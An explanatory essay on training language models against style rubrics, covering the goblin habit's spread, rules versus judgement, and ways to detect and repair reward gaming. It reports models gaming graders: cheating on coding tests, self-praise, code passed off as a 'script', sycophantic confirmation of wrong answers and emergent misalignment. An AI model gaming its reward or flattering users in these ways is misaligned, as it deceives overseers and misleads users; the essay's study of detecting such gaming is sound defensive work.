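With a hedging penalty of h = 0.04, the policy does best by expressing doubt below 80% confidence and answering plainly above that. With h = 0.25, it expresses doubt only below 50%, so a policy that is 60% sure sounds certain again. The studies discussed here don't seem to have tested a hedging penalty alongside a reward that penalizes false certainty, but the arithmetic suggests that a small hedging penalty can be useful in that case, because it removes trivial doubts and leaves the serious ones.

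### Training on questions that leave room for doubt

A policy can't learn when to hedge if it can answer all its training questions. Damani and colleagues dealt with this by altering HotpotQA. They kept both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the examples, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. Because similar questions came with full, partial or missing evidence, the policy's confidence had to depend on the evidence provided. They didn't also train a policy on the unaltered questions, so we don't know what effect removing paragraphs had.

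Those questions still have one correct answer, but Moonshot is also concerned about ambiguous and subjective ones. For some of these, a panel of experts could replace the answer key. Suppose 70 of 100 doctors would recommend treatment A, and the reward uses a Brier penalty to compare the policy's stated probability for A with the choice of one doctor picked at random. The average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is 70%, so the policy would learn to report how divided the experts are. Panels are expensive, though, and experts can agree on a wrong answer.

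A user who asks which of two job offers to accept presents a harder case, because the best choice may depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned. A probability is of little use here. The developer could instead write pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact, such as whether the user has children at school nearby, and add a third version that omits it. A good answer to the third version says that the choice depends on the missing fact. A judge can check this without knowing which job is better, as long as the rubric doesn't also require a single, well-defined answer.

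## How a rewarded habit spreads, and the dispute between rules and judgement

A style rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI rewarded its models for using playful language with ChatGPT users who chose a "Nerdy" personality, and the models began to mention goblins to other users as well. The case is unusually well documented, and it shows that rewarding a style can also reinforce habits the developer never intended to reward.

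### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to November 2025. Users had complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

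The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" but only 2.5% of its responses. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt asked for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor.

OpenAI then compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. As mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

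OpenAI had also reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI used an instruction instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bars the model from talking about such creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

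OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it goes further than the measurements:

| What OpenAI measured | What it inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward usually favoured answers with creature words | The reward favoured creature metaphors | The reward favoured playful answers, which happened to contain more creatures |
| Mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | The habit transferred from Nerdy training | Another part of training raised both |
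| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Reused outputs strengthened the habit | The examples had little effect, and the habit came from elsewhere |

A second training run without the Nerdy reward could have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one. OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the reward, which could have been a rubric, a reward model or something else.

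Readers of the post asked why the creatures were goblins. One suggestion was that the model had picked up the word from a popular blogger, who called GPT-5 his "research goblin". Others pointed out that people had noticed goblins in ChatGPT's answers by April 2025, months before the blogger's post. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may predate GPT-5.1. An early start is compatible with its account, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a policy already produces occasionally. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified a habit whose origin nobody has established.

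### Why a reward doesn't stay in one setting

The policy uses the same parameters for every system prompt. When training makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt, some of the parameters it changes also affect answers without that prompt. The Nerdy reward scored only Nerdy answers, so it did nothing to make the word less likely in other answers.

A simple model shows what can happen. Suppose the odds that an answer mentions a goblin are

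odds = shared factor × local factor,

where the shared factor applies under every prompt and the local factor under only one. Training multiplies the odds under the Nerdy prompt by nine. If the whole change is in the local factor, other answers stay as they were. If both factors triple, the odds elsewhere triple too, and if the whole change is in the shared factor, they rise ninefold. OpenAI's observation of nearly equal relative growth resembles the last case. Such growth is easy to miss at first, because a rise from 1 answer in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 leaves the word rare.

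*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates what determines the split by reproducing a version of the goblin case in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers that mention goblins, always under one system prompt, and then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. They did not use reinforcement learning. They repeated the experiment across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, including goblin mentions, for a total of 120 models.

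They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no role, and that this persona also influences its answers in other roles. If the training prompt resembles the default, training changes the shared persona and the habit spreads. They measured resemblance by comparing the model's average internal activations under each prompt with those under no prompt. The further a prompt was from the default before training, the more the habit stayed with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

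A habit trained under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" can spread to answers given under other prompts. After being trained to mention goblins under that prompt, Qwen mentioned them in 56.0% of answers with it and 39.4% of answers with other prompts. The rates for Llama were 60.1% and 50.5%.

One of the other training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Here the goblins mostly stayed put, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than elsewhere. That seems to count against OpenAI's explanation. But GPT-5.4 had been through a great deal of other training, and Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training changes the result. The table averages three persona prompts:

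| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default first, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The jump from 0.4% to 68.0% overstates the spread, because the default training had already put goblins in 46.4% of the other answers. The persona training then added about 22 points, although it had added almost nothing on a fresh model. A cleaner test used goblin training under the default prompt, then sycophancy training under a persona, because goblin training does not itself teach a model to agree with users. The sycophancy also spread further after goblin training, and the gap between the persona prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

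### What this means for a style rule

Most style rules are meant to apply to every answer, so developers will usually train them under ordinary prompts, where Zhao and colleagues saw habits spread widely. That is mainly an advantage for a rule against opening praise, but the habit may also reach texts the developer never considered. A wedding toast, or a teacher's comment on a good essay, may well need a compliment in the first sentence. If the training prompts include no requests like these, the reward won't teach the policy to treat them differently. Developers could check for this by running a few dozen such requests before and after training.

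A developer can try to confine a habit to one persona. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt. With this penalty, the rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning. On coding problems with a grader that the policy could fool, ordinary GRPO produced cheating in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the new penalty, neither rate exceeded 0.2%. The usual KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but it raised accuracy only from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 44.2% for the new penalty. Results varied by a few points between runs. OpenAI could have used something similar for the Nerdy reward. It would not suit a general rule against flattery, because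 such a rule is meant to change the model's default behaviour.

Linking a behaviour to a particular prompt does not reliably confine it to that prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie unsafe behaviour to an invented marker in the prompt. Prompts with related wording but no marker could still trigger the behaviour, and a negated version of the instruction often could too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs.

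The same looseness is welcome when the habit is a good one. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) studies software agents trained to use no more access than a task needs. It reports that an agent trained under a long prompt full of reminders completed 97.63% of routine test runs safely with that prompt and 97.39% with a one-line prompt.

### When one habit leads to another

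OpenAI's goblin habit kept its form as it spread, but a narrow reward can also change behaviour of a different kind. In the sycophancy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a student practising for a test proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model learns to reply with "Excellent work!" and a confirmation. The student is right in all 1,000 training examples. When the researchers tested the models on students who were wrong, the models confirmed the error 46% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the training and the prompt. The researchers compare these rates with one another rather than with the untrained model's, so the size of the increase is unclear. The cause is clearer, because the training examples fit the rules "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the student proposes" equally well.

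Research on cheating provides more worrying examples. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, reports that training models to exploit the grading of harmless tasks led to broader misaligned behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite it among several studies of this kind and reuse some of its data. However, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini trained to exploit rewards scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. The GPT-4o version did become more deceptive on three further tests, and the o3-mini version on all of these except the one for inventing facts. Cheating is closer to deception than an opening compliment is, so these results may not carry over to style.

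In June 2026, OpenAI published evidence of spread in the opposite direction. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, across twelve fields. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The assistant must clearly retract the claim, avoid inventing another citation and offer only claims the user can check.

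The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, and the average change was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. When the 5% came only from health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

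The trained behaviour was also harder to override. A system prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the new model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336.

OpenAI both built and tested these models, partly with internal evaluations, and the published error bars cover variation between test samples rather than between training runs. Good results from the health experiment also don't imply that a style rule, such as a ban on opening responses with praise, will generalise well. The experiment rewarded general virtues, such as honesty about evidence, within a narrow subject, whereas the ban covers one small behaviour across every subject.

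### The case for judgement

Anthropic and defenders of explicit rules disagree on several points, including whether narrow rules generalise well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Its authors grant that rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder for users to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model may rigidly follow a rule even where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and tries to explain the rules it keeps.

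Askell and colleagues also argue that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might generalise to seeing itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. That trait could do harm in many other settings.

They present this as Anthropic's current understanding and describe no experiment. The argument requires narrow training to affect behaviour elsewhere, which the studies above show can happen. It also requires the wider effect to follow the motive that the rule seems to imply, for which the evidence is weaker. The goblins spread even though they implied no particular motive. A model that confirms a student's wrong answer may have become eager to please, or it may simply have learned to answer yes.

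Even if the argument is right, it is strongest against rules that lack exceptions or explanations. A rubric can include exceptions, but it can't easily pass explanations on to the policy, which receives only the reward.

*Claude's Constitution* contains something close to a style rubric. It lists over-cautious habits that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid, such as wishy-washy answers, unrequested moralising, and caveats "that aren't necessary or useful". That qualification leaves room for honest doubt, but someone has to decide each time whether a caveat is useful. Moonshot's description of its ban on hedging has no such qualification.

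### The case for explicit rules

Boaz Barak works on alignment at OpenAI but wrote *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), his reply to Anthropic, in a personal capacity. He argues that Askell and colleagues miss one of the most important reasons for rules: people can debate them, decide on them, and then follow them even if they disagree. He values the Model Spec's changelog because it records those decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that the Spec combines background values with "explicit, legible rules", and that OpenAI can change individual elements in response to experience and feedback.

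Outside commentators disagree about which approach deserves more trust. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn that Anthropic's appeals to virtue ethics may obscure who holds power over the model's behaviour and who is accountable for it. *Model Integrity and Character* favours Anthropic's approach, arguing that integrity is a better basis for trust than compliance.

The clearest advantage of a written rule in training is that a developer can find and fix it, as with Mu and colleagues' propositions. Nobody had written a rule in favour of goblins, and OpenAI took months to trace the habit to a reward signal. Still, a published rule helps only if someone checks whether the model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

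The two positions overlap a good deal. Barak values a model's personality as well as its policies, and he wants models to use common sense in situations the rules didn't foresee. Anthropic has a few absolute prohibitions and issues more specific guidelines. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* says that Anthropic also spends dozens of pages on rules and values, and that the two positions differ on how models should handle uncertain cases. Barak wants models to interpret the rules and the intent behind them rather than make up their own rules.

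Rubric training further reduces the contrast between rules and judgement. Jagadeesh and colleagues used explicit criteria to reward situated judgement, with a new set for each conversation. A developer can therefore give the judge specific criteria to check without imposing the same rule on every answer.

### Three users

Barak discusses an example from *Claude's Constitution* in which a user asks whether they could have done anything to prevent their pet's death, and the true answer is yes. The suggested reply leaves that out. Barak thinks this may be fine if the user is really asking whether to blame themselves, but not if they want to know whether the vet failed them. A rule that requires a direct answer could favour "Yes, an earlier visit would probably have saved her", which is useful to the second user but cruel to the first. A rule that requires sympathy first could comfort the first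 user but leave the second without the information they need. Judgement works better here because the right reply depends on what the user is asking, though a firm rule against falsely claiming that nothing could have been done is still worth having.

Suppose a beginner who wants encouragement posts their first computer program, mentions that they nearly gave up, and asks whether it's any good. It works, apart from one bug. Under a strict ban on praise, the answer could mention little except the bug. Judgement without firm criteria is risky too, since human votes often favour agreeable answers, and the experiment with the greatest common divisors shows what can happen when every student in the training data is right. Two criteria would limit the damage: the answer must report the bug, and any praise must refer to something specific in the program. The training prompts should also include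 programs that don't work at all. How warm to sound and whether to mention minor faults to a beginner are better left to judgement.

**A founder who asks for a brutal review.** This case suits rules best because the user has stated the style they want. A judge can check that the review of a business plan starts with the most serious weakness and doesn't bury it in compliments. Barak found both companies' chatbots generally similar when he tried them for a lecture, but one exception he lists is that ChatGPT was willing to roast a "short balding CS professor", as the Model Spec stipulates. The judge also has to check that the weakness is real, because a blunt review can be wrong. When Cheng and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout to be direct, it condemned far more blameless people. A developer who rewards blunt reviews should test the grieving pet owner's question again afterwards, because Zhao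 and colleagues varied only the system prompt and leave open whether a context set by the user's own words confines a habit in the same way.

### Comparing the approaches directly

Barak found the two chatbots' answers more similar than different, and he suggests that the companies may differ partly in which documents they publish rather than in how they train. His demonstration was informal, and even a large comparison of ChatGPT with Claude couldn't isolate the effect of rules, because the models also differ in data, size and the rest of their training.

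Controlled experiments have tested parts of the question. Gunjal and colleagues found an advantage for prompt-specific lists, which supports adapting the standard to the situation, though they didn't test tone. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared situation-specific criteria with ordinary training, not with fixed rules.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same prompts, with the same judge and the same amount of computation. The judge would apply fixed style rules to one copy's answers and a description of the rules' purpose, with examples, to the other's. Both copies would then answer kinds of request absent from training, such as the wedding toast and the pet owner's question, and people who had seen neither set of instructions would compare the answers. If Anthropic's argument is right, the copy trained on fixed rules would do worse. If the two did equally well, a developer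 would have good reason to choose the rules, which are easier to check and correct.

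## Detecting gaming during training and repairing the rubric

A developer who trains against explicit rules needs to know during training whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge. The training reward doesn't show which, because it rises in both cases. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

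The following six checks, in this order, would catch most such failures.

### Hold out a judge from another family

Before training, the developer chooses a second judge that will never supply a reward. It should come from a different model family than the training judge and the policy, because judges often grade models from their own family too leniently. It can also be more expensive, since it grades only a few hundred answers at each check, not every rollout. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

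Choosing a held-out judge from a different model family isn't enough on its own. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with their panel on medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of verdicts, but Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it passed criteria that the panel failed. The developer should test the held-out judge against human labels for the style rule itself.

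A held-out judge reveals points that the policy earned only because of the training judge's particular weaknesses. It misses errors that both judges make, such as treating an inflated compliment as warmth. It also misses anything the rubric leaves out, because both judges apply the same rubric.

### Compare the two judges at fixed intervals

Both judges should grade answers to the same held-out prompts every 20 or 25 steps. Whether the scores rise or fall matters more than the gap between them. If the held-out judge is stricter, its score will be lower throughout but will still rise as the answers improve. As Yang, Guo and colleagues point out, a constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. A bias that changes with the policy's style could, for example if the held-out judge gives short answers lower scores and the policy's answers are getting shorter.

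The developer should also compare the verdicts on each style rule separately. Suppose the rule against opening with praise has a tenth of the rubric's weight, and the share of answers that the training judge wrongly credits with following it rises from 5% to 35%. The total score changes by only three points, which is easy to overlook.

### Compare answers without the rubric

At the same intervals, judges should compare the current policy's answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric. They should judge each pair in both orders, because they can favour whichever answer comes first. This check reveals damage that the rubric doesn't penalise. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues examined most closely, their panel picked the same winner with and without the rubric on only 27.8% of prompts.

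The check misses faults that the judges reward. A judge that scores confident answers higher will also score a policy higher when it stops expressing doubt. A comparison with the starting model can also hide a recent decline, because the policy may be worse than it was 100 steps ago but still better than it was at the start. Comparing the policy with its best earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) reveals such a decline. With 300 prompts, a preference rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small changes may be due to chance.

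### Count words, hedges and recurring phrases

Code can track the length of answers, the share that contain hedges, and the words and short phrases whose frequency has risen most since training began. Tracking word frequency could have flagged "goblin" before anyone suspected a problem. Hedge counts are most informative on questions with known answers, where the developer can count hedges separately for right and wrong answers.

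Detecting a change in how often a rare phrase appears takes a large sample. If a phrase goes from 1 answer in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000, a test set of 300 answers will contain only about six that use it. The rollouts are a better source because training already produces thousands of them.

Late in the training runs by Yang, Guo and colleagues, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science prompt hit the length limit. Simple counts would have caught both problems. Counts would miss a habit with no fixed wording, such as accepting a user's doubtful assumption. They also don't show whether a change is bad, since shorter answers, for example, may be what the developer wanted.

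### Have people read the highest-scoring answers

In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for inspecting the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Training reinforces these answers most strongly, so errors in their reward affect the policy most. One policy, asked for a sports broadcast script, returned Python code, which satisfied the criterion that the answer be "a script". Another answer ended with "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills". A person reading the answers notices such problems immediately, even if nobody thought to count them.

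Readers should see the answers before the scores or the rubric, so that the judge's priorities don't influence what they look for. They may still miss what training has removed, such as a hedge, so it helps to show the starting model's answer alongside. Readers can also miss rare habits, because a sample of 50 answers has only about a 40% chance of including a habit that occurs in 1% of all answers.

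### Set the stopping rule beforehand

The developer should write down which measurements will end the run, how far they must move, and which checkpoint to restore. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to explain away a bad result while the reward is still rising. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it gave good test results more weight than the testers' doubts.

Requiring two bad checks in a row before stopping helps prevent noise from ending a run early. The developer should also test the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, because the best of 20 checkpoints probably scored well partly by luck. A stopping rule can't catch a fault that none of the checks measures. It also can't show that a longer run would be free of gaming, since self-praise in the CHERRL experiments took hold only after more than 450 steps.

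### The self-internalisation gap

Regular grading by several strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the system prompt and have the current policy write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

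Δ = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)] / number of tokens.

If the policy gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, that answer contributes log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, Δ rises towards zero. If it learns tricks that only fool the judge, its ordinary answers may not get closer to those it writes with the rubric, and Δ may stop rising or fall.

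This requires the rubric-guided answers to be good, and they were. When given the rubric, even the untrained model earned a panel score of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. In the runs with the weak judge, the trained policy never scored that high without the rubric. The guided answers also stayed good throughout those runs, so any narrowing of the gap wasn't caused by a decline in their quality.

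Δ and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. Quantities that both rise during training often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, including the two with a weak judge, where the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. So the developer can stop when Δ levels off or turns down, and keep the checkpoint where it was highest. In medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, this checkpoint's panel score was at most 0.13% below the best. Choosing by training reward gave a score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, so stopping late did little harm by this measure.

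The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it probably can't detect faults in the rubric itself, which is a serious limitation. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, although rubric-free judges preferred the starting model. If the rubric bans hedges, for example, the gap will close as the policy stops expressing honest doubts.

The gap may also be insensitive to a narrow style rule. Suppose a ban on opening praise affects 10 tokens of a 300-token answer, and the policy assigns each of them half the probability without the rubric. Averaged over the whole answer, those tokens contribute only −0.02 to the gap. Calculating the gap over the first two sentences would make it more sensitive, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

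### Leaving out criteria at random

The simplest repair, Rubric Dropout, keeps the rubric's wording but leaves a new random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well under almost any selection. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

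These are their results for Qwen3-8B. The scores come from the stronger judge, and the last column gives the share of criteria that only the training judge marked as met.

| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Passed only by the training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
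| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science prompts, ordinary training reached a best score of 67.5%, while the policy with dropout later averaged 57.4%. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done better than one who used dropout and kept training, so dropout can supplement a stopping rule but can't replace it.

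The medical gains are also unreliable. Almost every result comes from a single run, but Yang, Guo and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on medical prompts with a 4-billion-parameter model. The later score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The larger model's seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria reward a tidy structure and ordinary dropout omits each one independently with a 50% chance, it omits all three together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and omits the whole group at once, which raises the chance of omitting all three to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. But one of these, for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, used the later run of each method,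 and ordinary dropout did better in the earlier runs.

Dropout suits long rubrics, like the medical ones, which averaged about 30 criteria. It always keeps at least three criteria, so the four-item bread rubric could lose only one at a time. If dropout removes correctness, which is worth three of the seven points, the wrong answer without praise earns all four remaining points. The correct answer with praise earns only three, so that step favours the wrong answer. Exempting correctness from dropout would prevent this. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exemptions as a possible extension but didn't try them.

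### Rewriting criteria as the policy exploits them

CARE changes the rubric during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with that reference. If the policy's answer met a criterion only through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Breaking an added rule reduces the reward to zero. If there is no trick, the judge finds the most important difference in quality and turns it into a sharper criterion. For the sports script, the judge added a requirement that the script be written for a broadcast and not be a computer program.

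Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 100 and then fell. With CARE, it rose for all 300 steps and reached 47%. Three further runs all ended at 45%, so the result seems reliable for this setup. The policy met every requirement on 68.5% of FollowBench prompts with CARE and 62.8% with fixed rubrics.

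The reference answer is essential. When Li and colleagues removed the reference answers from a version that only looked for tricks, the policy scored 77.4 on InFoBench, below the 81.2 it got with fixed rubrics. A bad repair can evidently be worse than none, especially since an answer that breaks a mistaken rule loses its whole reward.

CARE's repairs are also slow to take effect. A new criterion affects training only when the same prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later in these runs, so the repairs would help little in a single pass through the data. They also make the training reward harder to interpret, because it can fall when the rules get stricter.

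Li and colleagues describe two related methods that don't use a reference answer. Online rubric elicitation, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares answers from the current policy and a reference policy and derives new criteria from the differences. DR Tulu, a method for training models on in-depth research questions, compares all the policy's answers to the same prompt. Neither comparison can reveal a flaw that all the answers share, such as a compliment in every answer. Li and colleagues found that online elicitation scored 79.0 on InFoBench, also below fixed rubrics, but they were testing a competitor to their own method.

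### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding loopholes in a rubric before the policy can learn them. One model agent tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If a separate judge gives the answer full marks and a quality judge confirms the failure, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if it lowers the bad answer's score and passes a review. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds per prompt and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

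One example asks for the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how often rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Average accuracy across nine test sets was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 77.1% after adversarial repair. When the model only described possible defects, without writing a bad answer, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. Asking a chatbot to criticise its own rubric is therefore much less effective than trying to exploit it.

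The repaired rubrics also improved training. The researchers trained three Qwen models on 2,000 general chat prompts and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with the unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. A rival method had a slightly higher win rate before the length correction but only 31.9% after it, which suggests that it gained more from writing longer answers.

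RubricArmor might not close the loophole in a rule against opening praise. An attacking agent could easily move the compliment to the third sentence, but the quality judge must confirm that a defect substantially harms the task. A later compliment doesn't substantially harm a correct explanation, so the method would probably leave the rule unchanged. To use RubricArmor for style, a developer would have to tell the quality judge the rule's purpose and ask whether the answer defeats that purpose.

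### Rewarding precision, and using several judges

Rubrics that mostly list required content encourage padding. One remedy is to reward *precision*, the share of an answer's statements that are correct and useful, along with coverage, the share of required points that it includes. A standard way to combine them is

reward = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Under the earlier rubric with nine facts about bread, if the concise answer makes four statements, all of them required facts, its coverage is 0.44, its precision is 1, and its reward is 0.62. If the rambling answer includes seven of the facts among 20 statements, its coverage is 0.78, but its precision is 0.35 and its reward is only 0.48.

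The judge now has to find and check every statement in every rollout, which takes much more work than checking a list. It also has to decide what counts as useful. If it treats "this depends on your oven" as useless, the precision reward will train the model to leave out warranted doubts, just as a ban on hedging would.

Using several judges at once can reduce false credits, where a judge passes a bad answer. Suppose three judges make unrelated mistakes, and each passes 10% of bad answers and fails 5% of good ones. A majority vote passes 2.8% of bad answers. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers that to 0.1%, but it also fails about 14% of good answers. Voting doesn't help if the same flattering phrase fools all three judges. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reward models trained on the same data share errors that combining them can't correct.

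Extra judges also can't repair an incomplete rubric, since they would all apply the same one. Several judges are therefore more useful for monitoring, where they grade only a sample, than for supplying the reward on every rollout.

### Which repairs researchers have tested on style

| Repair | Tested on | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Medicine and science | No extra judge calls; Block Dropout needs one sorting of the criteria |
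| CARE | General instructions, including requests for a style | 41% more time per step, plus one reference answer per prompt |
| RubricArmor | General chat and health conversations | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, once |

CARE has the most direct evidence on style. Qwen2.5-7B met 48.0% of FollowBench's requests for a particular style before training, 91.0% after training with fixed rubrics, and 94.7% after training with CARE. Fixed rubrics therefore account for most of the near-doubling that Li and colleagues emphasise.

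The other evidence is less direct. On the HealthBench criteria for communication, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.3 with RubricArmor and 53.2 with unrepaired rubrics. In Rubric Dropout, dropping half the criteria raised the share of communication criteria that Qwen3-8B met only from 35.4% to 35.9%, while the share of clinical criteria it met rose from 50.2% to 54.1%. None of the three studies tested a developer's standing rule against flattery or hedging.

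### Does a related model reopen the loop?

A model that repairs a rubric determines what counts as a fault. If it has the same stylistic biases as the policy, it may not treat them as faults. CARE has this risk because Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the verdicts and the repairs for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the same family.

Li and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 audit Qwen2.5-72B's decisions about tricks. Both auditors agreed with 95.2% of the decisions when Qwen could see the reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it couldn't. Human reviewers of 200 cases agreed with 99.1% and 67.1%, respectively. An outside reference therefore makes a related judge much more reliable. The experiment doesn't show whether the reference helped because GPT-4.1 belongs to another model family or because any good example would help, since it didn't include reference answers written by Qwen.

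Comparing a policy's answers with reference answers also won't reveal habits that they share. If GPT-4.1 often ends its reference answers with a compliment, a policy that does the same won't look unusual. Li and colleagues screened the references for rubric compliance, factual errors and unsafe content, but this wouldn't remove a habit that the rubric doesn't mention.

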